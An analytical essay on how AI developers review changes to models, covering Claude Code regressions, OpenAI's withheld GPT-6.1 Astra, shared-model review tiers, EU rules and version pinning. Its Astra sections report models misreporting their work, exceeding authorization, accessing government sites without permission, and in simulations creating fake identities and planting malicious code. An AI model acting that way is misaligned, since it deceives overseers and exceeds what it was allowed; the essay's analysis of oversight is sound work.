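Anthropic's account of the decline in Claude Code covers three changes that went wrong for different reasons. The company received the first reports in early March 2026, and its staff initially struggled to distinguish them from normal variation in user feedback. The problems affected different groups of users on different dates, so together they looked like a general, inconsistent decline.

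When Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium on March 4, it knew from its tests that results would be slightly less intelligent and waits much shorter on most tasks. The company announced the change in the product and later made the setting easier to find, but most people kept the default. It restored high effort on April 7 because users said they would rather have better results and choose lower effort themselves for simple tasks.

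The tests had correctly predicted a loss of quality, but Anthropic misjudged how much its users would mind. Averaging the results over many tasks may also have made the loss look smaller than it was for people doing difficult work. A trial with some users could have revealed their preference before everyone got the new default.

The March 26 caching change was meant to make it cheaper to resume an old session, but a bug caused it to keep clearing the model's earlier reasoning. The bug got through human and automated reviews, unit and end-to-end tests, and use by Anthropic's own staff.

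The bug affected only sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, which a short test would not normally include. Two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. One ran only on Anthropic's internal servers, and the other, which changed how the product displayed reasoning, hid the bug in most command-line sessions. Engineers took over a week to find and confirm the cause, and fixed the bug 15 days after the release, on April 10.

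Moving this change to a higher tier might not have helped much if the tier only required more of the same checks. The change needed a test on the version customers had, in which someone left a session for an hour and then continued working. Anthropic later had two of its models review the faulty code. Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had the other code it needed for context, but the older Opus 4.6 did not. This tested only one known bug, so it doesn't show how many others the newer model would find.

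On April 16, Anthropic added two sentences to Claude's system prompt to make the new Opus 4.7 less wordy. They limited Claude to 25 words between steps such as running a program, and to 100 words in a final reply unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no decline on the tests Anthropic chose. During the investigation, staff removed prompt lines one at a time and ran a broader set of tests. One test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the limits on April 20.

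A drop of 3 percentage points in a model's success rate is easy to miss. Suppose a model solves 70% of programming tasks and a new prompt lowers this to 67%. If a team tests each version on a separate set of 500 tasks, two equally good versions will typically differ by about 3 points by chance. The team would need roughly 3,750 tasks per version for an 80% chance of detecting the decline at the usual standard of statistical significance. Testing both versions on the same tasks would reduce this number, but a small test suite would still often miss small declines.

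Anthropic had some reason to expect this problem. It knew that Opus 4.7's wordiness made it smarter on hard problems, so a strict word limit could plausibly make it worse at them. The limit also applied to older models, although the company had introduced it while preparing for Opus 4.7.

Under its new rules, Anthropic will review prompt edits more like retraining. Staff must run a broad set of tests on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and apply changes meant for one model only to that model. More employees will use the exact version of Claude Code that customers have. Any change that "could trade off against intelligence" will also get a longer trial period, more tests and a gradual release.

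That last rule works only if someone recognizes the danger beforehand. Staff would probably have applied it to the lower reasoning effort and perhaps to the word limit, but they could easily have overlooked the caching change, which was only meant to save computation. The requirement to test every prompt edit does not depend on anyone recognizing the danger, but it would not have covered the caching change either.

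### Why OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to introduce in October. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that the model was better than earlier ones at finishing difficult tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was worse than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, in two ways. The new model was not always honest with users about what it had or had not done. It also exceeded its authorization by continuing tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe.

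In *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*, Kobie (2026) reports that Jain described a trade-off. OpenAI wants a model to stay within the scope of its task, but does not want it to become lazy and give up when it meets an obstacle. The persistence that made GPT-6.1 Astra more useful could also have made it more likely to ignore a limit. A review that measured only completed tasks would have counted some of this behavior as an improvement, much as the GPT-4o trial counted approval as one.

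Unlike in the GPT-4o case, OpenAI already had tests for the behavior that went wrong. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), its safety report on the earlier model, lists separate tests of whether the model obeyed restrictions and whether it deceived users, including one with a broken search tool. Reviewers could therefore compare the new version with a recent baseline. In early 2025, deception test results had mostly been used to track progress, but in this case they contributed to a decision against release.

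This is consistent with OpenAI's promise after the GPT-4o update, but the company was also under unusual pressure. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, reports that OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models a week earlier, after disclosing that its agents had exceeded their instructions and accessed government websites without authorization. It is hard to know whether the same test results would have stopped a release without that pressure.

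Doing no worse than the previous model is also a weak standard if the previous model is unsafe. On the day of OpenAI's announcement, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra had carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations, at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. It had created fake identities to deceive software developers and delivered malicious code to open-source projects. Jackson (2026) pointed out in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* that GPT-6 Astra was already on sale. Reviewers should therefore compare a new version with both the old version and a fixed limit.

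OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol in November. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the company's finding that both models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work. This resembles one of the problems that had stopped GPT-6.1. The problem may have been milder this time, but outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI used the same standard both times without knowing the limits it applied. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognizing tests, and Mowshowitz argued that similar scores on such tests probably meant OpenAI was losing ground.

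### Should the developer make the decision?

Outside experts mostly welcomed OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra but objected that it was voluntary. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative called for independent oversight and a way to find out how companies make such decisions. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield wanted governments to set enforceable limits and thought clear regulation mattered more than slowing development.

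Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, found it odd that people debated whether to release AI that sometimes fails, when nobody would ask whether to sell a car whose brakes sometimes failed. The comparison is useful but does not settle who should decide, because American carmakers also certify their own vehicles.

Jackson argued against leaving the decision to OpenAI because the company faces commercial pressure. Some users responded to the news by promising to switch to Anthropic's models, and a competitor could gain by releasing its own model during the delay. A company might resist this pressure once and give in the next time. Jackson took seriously the suspicion that OpenAI was seeking publicity, but noted that investors had begun to react badly to safety concerns, which makes this less convincing.

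The developer has advantages as a reviewer because it can examine a model before anyone else has it and can act without waiting for a regulator, as OpenAI did. Outside reviewers would need similar access and enough technical staff to avoid relying on the company's summary. They could start by checking whether the company set its limits before seeing the results and whether it followed them, which would take much less work than repeating every test.

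Barez and Baronchelli also doubted that testing could resolve the issue. Barez warned that training a model to do better on the tests it failed might leave the underlying cause in place, so OpenAI would need evidence that any improvement extended beyond those tests. Baronchelli's research found that groups of AI agents can behave in ways that tests of a single agent do not predict, and that group size can change the outcome. A review of one agent might therefore miss a problem that appears when a customer runs a hundred.

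A model withheld from customers still poses a risk inside the company. Jackson criticized OpenAI for repeatedly failing to contain its models during development, which had led agents to target outside organizations. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*, quotes Jain as saying that development should be safe both inside the company and after release. If employees can connect a model to the internet, their use of it is a deployment and needs its own consequence rating.

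### Comparing the cases

| Change | How the developer treated it | What the checks found | Time live | Main changes afterward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | A subtle personality update | Good scores, but doubts among testers | About five days | Sycophancy tests; behavior can block a release |
| Grok, May 2025 | Not submitted for review | Nothing, because someone bypassed them | Hours | Approval for prompt edits; published prompts; constant monitoring |
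| Grok, July 2025 | An upstream code update | Not disclosed | 16 hours | Old code removed; system restructured |
| Claude Code, reasoning effort | Slightly lower quality for shorter waits | The expected small loss | 34 days | High effort restored as the default |
| Claude Code, caching | An efficiency improvement | No fault | 15 days | More staff on the public version; better code review |
| Claude Code, word limit | Tuning for a new model | No decline on the chosen tests | Four days | Broad tests for every prompt edit |
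| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | A new model | Less honesty about its actions; exceeding its authorization | Never released | Work on the safety of later models |

The term "misclassification" fits GPT-4o best, and probably the word limit and the July Grok update, but it is a stretch for the other two changes. The reasoning-effort change was a poor trade-off that Anthropic made knowingly. The caching bug passed extensive checks that did not include the situation that triggered it. Review tiers would help with these two only if the higher tiers required different evidence, such as a trial with real users or a test of long, interrupted sessions.

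How long each problem lasted depended more on how visible it was than on how much harm it did. Anyone on X could read Grok's offensive posts, which stopped within a day. A programmer who got slightly worse code could not easily tell whether to blame the model, the task or bad luck, and the lower reasoning effort stayed in place for over a month. A developer that relies on complaints will therefore tend to correct embarrassing faults before subtle ones, even when the subtle ones are more dangerous.

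These faults became public because users noticed them or the developer chose to announce them. Experts cited by Georgetown Law warn that future sycophancy may be more skillful and harder to detect. If a developer has already released an update with that kind of sycophancy, there may be no written account of it.

The companies' accounts differ in quality. Anthropic and xAI removed instructions one at a time and observed the effects, which gives good evidence about the cause. OpenAI gave a plausible explanation of how its training changes had combined, but called it an early assessment and said only that each change may have played a part. All three companies had an interest in presenting their faults as limited and already fixed. Investigators published a full reconstruction of the MCAS case based on internal records, but no outside body did the same for these companies.

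The cases cannot show how often a light review leads to trouble, because the developers did not report how many similar changes went well. Suppose a company gives 1,000 changes a light review and 20 a full review in one year, and four of the lightly reviewed changes and one of the fully reviewed changes cause incidents. The lightly reviewed changes cause four times as many incidents, but their incident rate is 0.4%, compared with 5% for the fully reviewed ones. Those rates would not show that the light review was better, since the company presumably chose the riskier changes for full review.

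Developers could provide much of the missing information without revealing how their models work. They could publish how many changes went through each level of review, how many they stopped, and how many they later rolled back. If they also applied the full review to a random sample of low-tier changes, they could estimate how many faults the lighter checks let through.

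## General-purpose models that serve many deployments at once

Matching the review of a change to its consequences is fairly simple when the software has one job. A flight computer controls one type of aircraft, so its makers can trace a fault to its worst result. Companies build a *general-purpose model* into many products, and may use the same weights to suggest recipes, draft advertisements and advise patients with chest pain, all at the same time. When the developer retrains those weights, all of these products can change together.

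### The highest-tier rule

A shared model can fail in every product that uses it, so a cautious reviewer would rate it by its most dangerous deployment. Under this *highest-tier rule*, a model that serves both a recipe assistant and a clinic gets the clinic's tier. The problem is that almost every popular model serves something like the clinic. Even if only one deployment in 1,000 could kill or permanently injure someone, a model with 5,000 deployments would have a 99.3% chance of serving at least one of them (1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰). Every change to the model would then go in the top tier, and the tiers would no longer help the developer tell changes apart.

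The developer of a general-purpose model can't rule out high-stakes uses by listing what the model is used for, because the list would be incomplete. It sells access to companies that build products for other companies, and it may have agreed not to read some customers' data. If it has published the weights, it doesn't know who runs them. Uses also change after release, as OpenAI found when people began asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. Rating the model by its typical use would be worse. If most people used the model for recipes and one clinic used it to treat patients, the clinic would hardly affect the average, and a change that could kill its patients would get only the level of review suited to recipes.

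Safety engineers already apply this rule by default. When parts with different integrity levels share a computer in a car, ISO 26262 requires the carmaker to develop all of them to the highest of those levels, unless the carmaker can show that the less critical parts cannot interfere with the others. The aviation and medical software standards have similar defaults. Anyone who wants AI developers to adopt tiers from these industries has to include this rule or explain why it should not apply.

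The rule may even be too lenient, because a developer that looked only at its most dangerous customer would underestimate the harm a bad update could do. An update to a shared model can cause the same mistake in a thousand clinics on the same morning, whereas a thousand triage nurses make different mistakes on different days. The clinic in the earlier comparison missed one emergency every four days after its update, so a thousand clinics like it would miss 250 a day. R-BED counts such *common-cause failures* as part of a consequence's scale, which Srivastava keeps separate from the harm each failure does.

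### One product in every tier

Some products span the tiers by themselves. ChatGPT's users ask for recipes, help with homework and jokes, and some of them are thinking about suicide. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), the company estimated that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so this was about 1.2 million people. By November 2026, according to the research company Sacra, OpenAI's Adam Fry was giving a figure of 1.2 billion weekly users. If the share has stayed the same, the number of people is now:

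**1,200,000,000 × 0.0015 = 1,800,000 a week**

The 1.8 million figure is rough. OpenAI warned that its estimates could change materially because the conversations are rare and small differences in method can greatly alter the result. Its detector can't catch enough real cases without some false alarms. If it wrongly flagged one user in 1,000, about 1.2 million of the 1.8 million would be false alarms. It could also miss people who never state their intentions openly. The share used for the estimate is also a year old and may not fit people who have joined since.

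The user count is uncertain too. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* reports that one person with several accounts, devices or cookies can count more than once. OpenAI mentions only "more than 1 billion" weekly users in *A milestone in expanding access to AI*. At the same share, that would mean at least 1.5 million people. Even if the true number were a tenth of the estimate, 180,000 people a week would still bring thoughts of suicide to a product that mostly handles trivial requests.

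Ordinary testing could easily miss messages that show signs of suicidal thoughts. OpenAI estimates that about one ChatGPT message in 2,000 contains such signs, explicit or implicit. A reviewer who drew 299 messages at random would have an 86% chance of getting none of these (0.9995²⁹⁹), so the reviewer would need a test set written for the purpose. OpenAI has one with more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide. Automated graders scored an updated GPT-5 at 91% on it, up from 77% for the previous version. OpenAI chose cases that models tend to fail, so users would see bad replies much less often than 9% of the time.

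The results also depend on who grades the replies. The clinicians who rated replies for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, so a small difference in scores between two versions might reflect the graders more than the models.

OpenAI already included suicide and self-harm in its standard safety tests. In October 2025, it said it would also test future models for other mental health emergencies and for emotional reliance on the chatbot. If it runs these tests on every new model, whatever the model is for, it is applying a version of the highest-tier rule to a few kinds of harm.

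### The cost of the highest tier for every change

A developer could accept the rule and give every change to a shared model the strictest review. The illustrative top tier described earlier requires at least 2,995 clean trials, which take a clinician about 100 hours to grade. If the developer makes 200 changes a year to the model, its prompts and the software around it, grading would take 20,000 hours a year, the full-time work of about 11 clinicians. A large AI company could pay for that without much difficulty.

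But that covers only one dangerous use. If the model also helped with drug doses, child protection and electrical repairs, clinicians who understood triage could not grade the rest. With 50 such uses, reviewing the same 200 changes would take a million hours a year and about 560 specialists, which few companies would pay for when a change is as minor as adjusting a greeting.

Delay would be harder to avoid than cost. If each review took two weeks and the developer ran one at a time, it could finish 26 a year, so it would have to review its 200 changes in groups of about eight. Grouping changes makes a fault harder to trace, and one bad change delays the rest of its group.

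Review also delays fixes. Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of the 1.8 million people receive a harmful reply, or 90,000 a week. OpenAI estimated that its October 2025 update had reduced undesirable replies about self-harm and suicide by 65% in real use. An equally effective update would prevent 58,500 harmful replies a week, so a two-week review would let through 117,000 that the update would have prevented. Skipping the review would also be risky, because an update that accidentally doubled the rate would add 90,000 harmful replies a week until somebody noticed.

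The rule makes more sense if it applies only to retraining. A developer that retrained its model five times a year would need 25,000 hours, or about 14 specialists, to cover all 50 uses. That seems reasonable, since even a short training run can have wide effects.

The other difficulty, which money can't solve, is that part of a top-tier review has to happen where people use the system. For the clinic, the top tier included running the new version beside the old one and having a nurse check every reply. A developer can test the uses it knows about, but it can't do this in a clinic it has never heard of, so someone else has to test the rest.

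### Keeping dangerous and harmless parts apart

The safety standards have an exception to the highest-tier rule. DO-178C allows programs with different software levels to share a computer if the manufacturer can show *partitioning*, which means that no program can alter another's code, inputs, outputs or stored data, or use the processor outside its own turn. The software that enforces these limits must meet at least the highest level assigned to any program it separates.

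ISO 26262 has a similar condition, called *freedom from interference*. Suppose one computer in a car runs both the brakes and the music player. Hardware can stop the music player from writing to the braking program's memory, a timer can cut it off if it runs too long, and checks on each message can catch corrupted data. Engineers can test these protections by deliberately causing faults in the music player and checking whether the brakes still work. If they do, the carmaker can develop the music player under lighter rules.

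Shared weights have no barriers between deployments. The same weights produce a recipe assistant's recipes and a clinic's advice about chest pain, so training the model to write shorter recipes can also change the medical advice. In some large models, each word passes through only part of the weights, but training doesn't divide those parts by product, so the clinic and the recipe assistant still share most of them. Engineers can compare the clinic's answers before and after a change, but no barrier in the model prevents those answers from changing.

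A developer can avoid this by not sharing the changed part between deployments. It can train an *adapter* for a shop instead of retraining the whole model. An adapter is a small set of additional weights that the server loads only for that shop's requests. The adapter could still make the shop's assistant behave badly in unexpected ways, but it can't affect the clinic as long as the server never loads it there, which the developer can check with ordinary software tests.

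A prompt written for one product can stay separate in the same way. The recipe assistant's instructions never reach the model when a patient writes to the clinic, so an edit to them can be reviewed at the recipe assistant's tier. A default prompt that the developer adds to every customer's requests is shared, so the highest-tier rule applies to it.

OpenAI has used a product's instructions to deal with a fault in a shared model. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that the new models tended to leave out obstacles when reporting their work, and that instructions added to Codex, the company's coding agent, substantially reduced this tendency.

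OpenAI could make this fix without retraining the models or changing anyone else's product. Limiting edits to Codex contains the harm from a bad one, but it also means other products don't benefit from a good one. A hospital that connected the same model to its own software would not get the Codex instructions. If the model then summarized a patient's records and failed to mention that the allergy file was missing, a doctor might assume the patient had no allergies. The hospital could learn little about this risk from OpenAI's results for Codex, so developers should publish both the fault and the wording that reduced it.

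The Codex instructions also depend on the model to follow them, and the next version of the model might do so less reliably even if the instructions stay the same. In R-BED, Srivastava requires each limit on what a system may do to rest on a mechanism that works independently of the model's output, such as the server check on refunds, so a model update cannot change the limit.

This kind of protection works best when the danger comes from an action, such as paying money or deleting a file, and less well when it comes from what the assistant says. A simple program can send every mention of chest pain to a nurse, but it can't detect every time the assistant omits a needed warning.

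A developer can also separate conversations instead of products. OpenAI said in October 2025 that it was moving sensitive conversations from other ChatGPT models to safer ones. In principle, the models that handle recipes could then get a lighter review. The sorting software would need the strictest review, for the same reason that aviation's partitioning software does. If it missed 10% of the 1.8 million people each week, 180,000 would remain with a lightly reviewed model. Some would show signs of distress only after the model had already replied many times.

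### Components built for assumed uses

Car-part suppliers also have customers they don't know in advance. A company may sell the same computer chip for use in brakes, power steering and window motors, possibly in cars nobody has designed yet. ISO 26262 lets the supplier develop such a part as a *safety element out of context*. The supplier writes down assumptions about how carmakers will use the part, including the integrity level it will need, and develops the part to meet them. The supplier then gives the carmaker these assumptions along with the safety evidence.

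The carmaker has to check each assumption against the actual car. For instance, the supplier may have assumed that a separate timer will restart the chip if it freezes. If the car has no such timer, the carmaker must add one, get the supplier to change the chip, or show that the difference doesn't matter. This saves the supplier from having to learn about every car and the carmaker from having to repeat all of the supplier's work.

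AI companies could divide their work like this. The developer would review a change by what it does to the model's capabilities and general behavior, since only the developer can examine the model closely. Each deployer would review the change by what a failure could do in its own product. The developer's published assumptions would connect the two reviews, as in this invented example:

| The developer's assumption | The clinic's situation | What the clinic should do |
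|---|---|---|
| Conversations have no more than 50 messages | Few go beyond 20 | Rely on the developer's tests of length |
| Users write in English | A quarter write in Spanish | Run its own tests in Spanish |
| A qualified person reads medical advice before anyone acts on it | A nurse reads it afterward | Change the procedure, or not use the model for triage |

With each update, the developer would report which assumptions and test results had changed. If the new version had become less reliable after 15 messages, the clinic would know it could no longer rely on the developer's tests of conversation length. A developer could also offer different grades of one model, much as chip suppliers do. A hospital might pay more for a version that had gone through stricter tests and changed only once a year.

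The comparison has limits. Nobody can list everything a language model does the way a chip's maker can list the chip's instructions, so a change may affect something that no assumption covers. Also, a carmaker employs safety engineers, but a small clinic may have nobody who can write a test for an AI model. If 1,000 clinics each spent 100 hours on the same update, most of those 100,000 hours would go to repeating one another's work. A medical association or the developer could instead run a common set of tests, and each clinic would then check only what was unusual about its own patients and procedures.

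ChatGPT is also a case where review can't be divided between developer and deployer, because OpenAI is both and the product is as general as the model. No downstream deployer limits ChatGPT to a narrow use such as recipes, so OpenAI has to do both reviews and assume that some uses have serious consequences.

### The argument over the EU's tiers

Legal scholars had much the same dispute about the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's original proposal, in April 2021, sorted AI systems by intended purpose and had no separate rules for general-purpose models. In *ChatGPT and the AI Act* (2023), Natali Helberger and Nicholas Diakopoulos argued that this approach did not fit systems like ChatGPT, because they are not built for one setting and too many people use them in too many ways for a developer to predict the risk from a stated purpose. They suggested treating general-purpose systems as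 a separate category and making developers monitor systemic risks, as EU law already required of the largest online platforms.

Philipp Hacker, Andreas Engel and Marco Mauer defended tiers based on use in *Regulating ChatGPT and other Large Generative AI Models* (2023). They were responding to a draft from the EU's member governments that was close to the highest-tier rule, since it would have extended many of the high-risk duties to general-purpose systems that might be put to a high-risk use. They objected that developers would have to analyze the risks of every conceivable application, which was practically impossible, and that only the largest companies could afford to try. They wanted most of the duties to attach to particular high-risk applications, with some rules for developers on matters such as training data and sharing information with companies that build on their models.

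The draft also exempted a developer that excluded all high-risk uses in its instructions. More than 50 researchers and advocates opposed this kind of exemption in *General Purpose AI Poses Serious Risks, Should Not Be Excluded From the EU's AI Act*, a 2023 policy brief published by the AI Now Institute. They argued that developers should not be able to avoid responsibility with a standard legal disclaimer, and that some faults enter a model during development and the companies that later build on it can do little about them.

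That criticism also applies to published assumptions of use. A developer can easily write "Not for medical advice," but people will ask for medical advice anyway. A developer should not get credit for an assumption that it knows its users ignore. Carmakers have to confirm a supplier's assumptions about a part before they build it into a car, but nobody checks the developer's assumptions when someone opens a chatbot on a phone.

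The final Act combined the two positions. It kept the high-risk tiers for uses, added duties for general-purpose models based partly on how much computing their training used, and required the models' developers to give documentation to companies that build on them. Hacker and colleagues were right that a developer can't assess every application, and Helberger and Diakopoulos were right that stated purposes don't capture how people use a chatbot. But comforting a suicidal person, which may be among the most serious uses of ChatGPT, is neither on the Act's list of high-risk uses nor one of the four systemic risks that every company signing the EU's code of practice must consider.

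### Fixed versions and time to retest

A deployer can review an update before adopting it only if the old version keeps working in the meantime. Many developers allow this through *version pinning*, in which each version of a model has a fixed name, often with a date. A company that requests a version by name keeps getting that version, while one that requests "the latest model" gets the most recent release. Pinning lets the clinic stay with a version it has tested while the recipe assistant moves to the new one on the day it is released.

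Pinned versions don't last forever, because it costs money to keep old models running. Zava (2026) notes in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* that on September 30, 2026, Anthropic gave customers 61 days' notice that it would retire a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on November 30. OpenAI had scheduled the shutdown of its Evals tool for the same day, so a company that used the tool for its tests might have had to replace the model and the tool at once. Zava, who writes about AI operations, argues that customers can't tell from a retirement date whether the replacement will work for them, so they also need access to the new model while the old one is still available.

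The US General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal agencies, has a contract clause on language models that appeared in September 2026 and took effect on October 19. According to Zava, the clause requires a contractor that replaces or discontinues a model to make reasonable efforts to let the government use the old and new versions side by side. The minimum period is 30 days for a major version and 15 for a minor one.

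The two periods depend on how large the change is, not on what the agency uses the model for. They might be generous for an office that drafts newsletters. They would be short for the clinic, if it had a similar contract. Suppose the clinic ran the new version silently on all 500 of its daily conversations, graded every reply and found no failures. The longer the window, the more it could rule out:

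| Window | Conversations | Failure rate is below (95% confidence) | Missed emergencies a year, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 days | 7,500 | 0.040% | 3.6 |
| 30 days | 15,000 | 0.020% | 1.8 |
| 61 days | 30,500 | 0.010% | 0.9 |

The last column assumes, as before, that the nurse misses 5% of bad replies. Only the 61-day window would bring the clinic below one missed emergency a year, and the grading would take about 1,000 hours. A contract that set review windows according to consequences would give the longest one to the deployer with the most to lose, even for a minor version.

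Some changes to a model don't change its name, so the GSA clause also requires contractors to report a material change that weakens a model's safeguards, increases bias or makes its answers less accurate. They have seven calendar days to report it, according to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026). The period starts when the contractor identifies the change, and an agency may already have been using the worse model for weeks. The March 2026 draft was stricter in this respect because it called for advance notice of material changes, according to Venable's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* (2026).

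Advance notice would help deployers more, but only with changes that the contractor knows are material. OpenAI thought its flattering update was subtle, and Anthropic did not know about its caching bug, so neither company could have given a useful warning. The final clause partly makes up for this by letting the government run its own automated tests on the system as its employees use it, and suspend use at any time. An agency that ran such tests every night could find a fault before the contractor did.

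The clause is weaker when the contractor doesn't make the model, since the contractor can't control when another company retires it. If another company controls the retirement date, the contractor only has to pass on the notice within five business days of receiving it and make best efforts to provide the new version once it becomes available. Smaller contractors may have trouble even with the notices. GovWin IQ's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh*, which discussed the March draft, warned that small businesses might struggle to keep up when the AI platform they use changes often.

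Few other customers have the government's bargaining power. The GSA clause overrides conflicting terms in a contractor's own policies and click-through agreements, as the law firm Wiley explains in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). A clinic that signs up on a website usually has to accept the posted terms. Zava recommends that private buyers ask for a similar arrangement when they renew a contract, and that they prepare their own test cases beforehand. Writing tests after a 30-day window opens could use up most of the time available to run them.

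Pinning a model version keeps the weights the same, but the developer may still change the server software, the safety filters or a default setting. None of the three changes that harmed Claude Code in 2026 altered the weights. Pinning also preserves a model's faults. If a developer learned that an old model gave dangerous advice about overdoses, it would be wrong to leave that model running for another 61 days so that customers could finish testing its replacement. The contract should let the developer withdraw such a version immediately, and the clinic should have enough nurses on call to manage without it.

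### Which changes the objection covers

Whether the objection succeeds depends mostly on how many products share the part that changes, and on whether their deployers can refuse the change.

| Change | Who gets it | Does the highest tier apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining that replaces the current model for everyone | Every product built on the model | Yes |
| A new version offered beside the old one | Deployers who choose to move | For the developer's own review, yes; each deployer can then use its own tier |
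| A new model or prompt for a general chatbot | People with trivial and grave needs | Yes |
| A prompt, tool or adapter for one narrow product | That product's users | Only if the product itself is in the top tier |
| Shared filters, settings or server software | Every product that runs on them | Yes, unless the developer can limit the change to some products |
| Publication of the weights | Anyone who downloads them | Yes, and nobody can reverse it later |

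The objection is right about changes to shared weights and general chatbots. A developer can't justify a low tier for these changes by saying that most uses are harmless, and it should assume that a grave use exists even before it learns of one. The objection fails for changes confined to one narrow product, where the deployer knows the use and can choose a tier for it.

New versions that run beside old ones fall in between. A deployer with its own tests and enough time can decide when to switch. One without tests will probably switch on the last day the old version is available, and its users will then depend entirely on the developer's review. The developer should therefore plan for deployers that won't test.

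Changes to single products may well be the most common. Suppose that of the developer's 200 changes, five retrain the model, 15 affect shared software or the general chatbot, and 180 affect one narrow product each. The highest-tier rule would cover the first 20 changes, plus any of the 180 that affected a product like the clinic's, instead of all 200. Testing those first 20 for all 50 dangerous uses would take about 56 specialists rather than 560.

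Some of the 20 changes would need less than the full set of tests. If an engineer changes how the server stores its logs, the developer can check that the model receives exactly the same text and settings as before, and produces the same answers when the random choices are held fixed. That evidence has to be strong, because a mistake would reach every product, but a program can gather it in an afternoon, and no clinician has to read anything.

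## Whether tiered review does better than one standard for all changes

Under tiered review, reviewers spend less time on most changes so that they can spend more on a few. This does better than one standard only if the stricter review finds many more faults than the lighter one, and if most of the dangerous changes reach the strict tier. Aircraft makers have used software levels for decades, but there is very little evidence on whether the stricter levels lead to fewer dangerous failures.

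### What researchers know about software levels

Engineers examined finished avionics code from British military aircraft using static analysis, which looks for errors in a program's text without running it. *Software Static Code Analysis Lessons Learned* (German, 2003) reports no significant difference in the rate of anomalies between Level A and Level B code under DO-178B, the predecessor of DO-178C. About 1% of all anomalies had safety implications.

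The programming language made a much bigger difference. Programs in C averaged between 26 and 167 anomalies per thousand lines, while those in SPARK, a restricted language designed for rigorous checking, averaged four. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the language either, because a team that chooses SPARK may also be more careful in other ways.

The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) made the result for Levels A and B well known. Its committee noted that Level A's main extra requirement was a demanding kind of test coverage, and inferred that this testing did little to find the serious defects that remained. In a survey the committee cited, 59% of respondents said such testing rarely revealed errors, and 12% said it never did.

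This is evidence against fine distinctions near the top of the scale. Level A has only two more objectives than Level B, so comparing them is little help in judging the much larger gap between Level A and Level D. That gap matters more to anyone deciding whether a recipe assistant can have a lighter review than a clinic's assistant. Daniels (2014), in *The Efficacy of DO-178B*, found no public data on how defect rates differ across the five levels.

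Other industries use *safety integrity levels* (SILs), from the general standard IEC 61508. Each of the four levels combines a target rate of dangerous failures with a list of recommended development methods. In *SILs and Software*, Bishop (2005) saw no technical basis for linking the methods to the targets. Each higher level requires a tenfold cut in the rate of dangerous failures, and it is hard to tell whether the additional methods achieve that.

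Bishop had data on one system developed to SIL 1, the lowest level. Its developers found 800 faults in 200,000 lines of code, 25 of them dangerous, and probably missed one or two other dangerous ones. From this, Bishop calculated that the software might fail dangerously as often as once every 1,440 hours, whereas SIL 1 requires at least 100,000 hours between such failures. The system then ran for 3,000 hours without a dangerous failure, which is encouraging but much too short to show that it met the target. The software was acceptable in practice because other protections limited the harm.

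In *Software Safety*, McDermid (2001) asked how far anyone could show that risk varies with level. In the same year, McDermid and Pumfrey asked why published safety standards differed so much. If two standards require different methods for equally dangerous software, at most one can require the best methods. This matters because developers justify safety-critical software mainly by appealing to the standards, as Weaver, McDermid and Kelly point out in *Software Safety Arguments*.

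In *Nothing is Certain but Doubt and Tests*, McDermid (2014) later proposed a test that doesn't depend on counting accidents. In a sound set of levels, each step up should leave less uncertainty about the software. Experts could check this on paper, students could try it in an experiment, and companies could compare real projects. McDermid suspected that the European railway software standard, which calls for the same measures at its two highest levels, would fail.

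AI review tiers based on the number of trials would partly pass McDermid's test. If 29 trials without a failure show that the failure rate is below 10%, and 2,995 show that it is below 0.1%, the higher tier leaves less uncertainty, at least about the failures the trials cover. No such calculation supports the other requirements of a high tier, such as a separate test team or a senior approver.

The older findings also apply only partly to AI. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) warns that traditional ways of verifying code may not be enough for machine-learning components, and that engineers have to rely on testing. How well people inspect C code is therefore weak evidence of how well they would find a fault in a retrained model.

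### Why aviation's safety record cannot settle the question

Supporters of levels can point out that flying is very safe. In 2014, Daniels noted that more than 22,000 certified jets were in service and that nobody had attributed the loss of an airliner in passenger service to software failure. The two 737 MAX crashes came later, but they point more to flaws in the software's requirements than in its code. Daniels had already seen this in earlier incidents, most of which involved software that correctly carried out unsafe requirements.

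Graydon and Holloway, who reconstructed the reasoning behind DO-178C, argue in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment* that such a record doesn't show that a standard works. Careful developers might produce safe software with or without the standard, and several people at a NASA workshop on the subject thought the best teams would. Assessors also interpret the same standard differently, and the accidents that matter most are too rare for counts to be informative.

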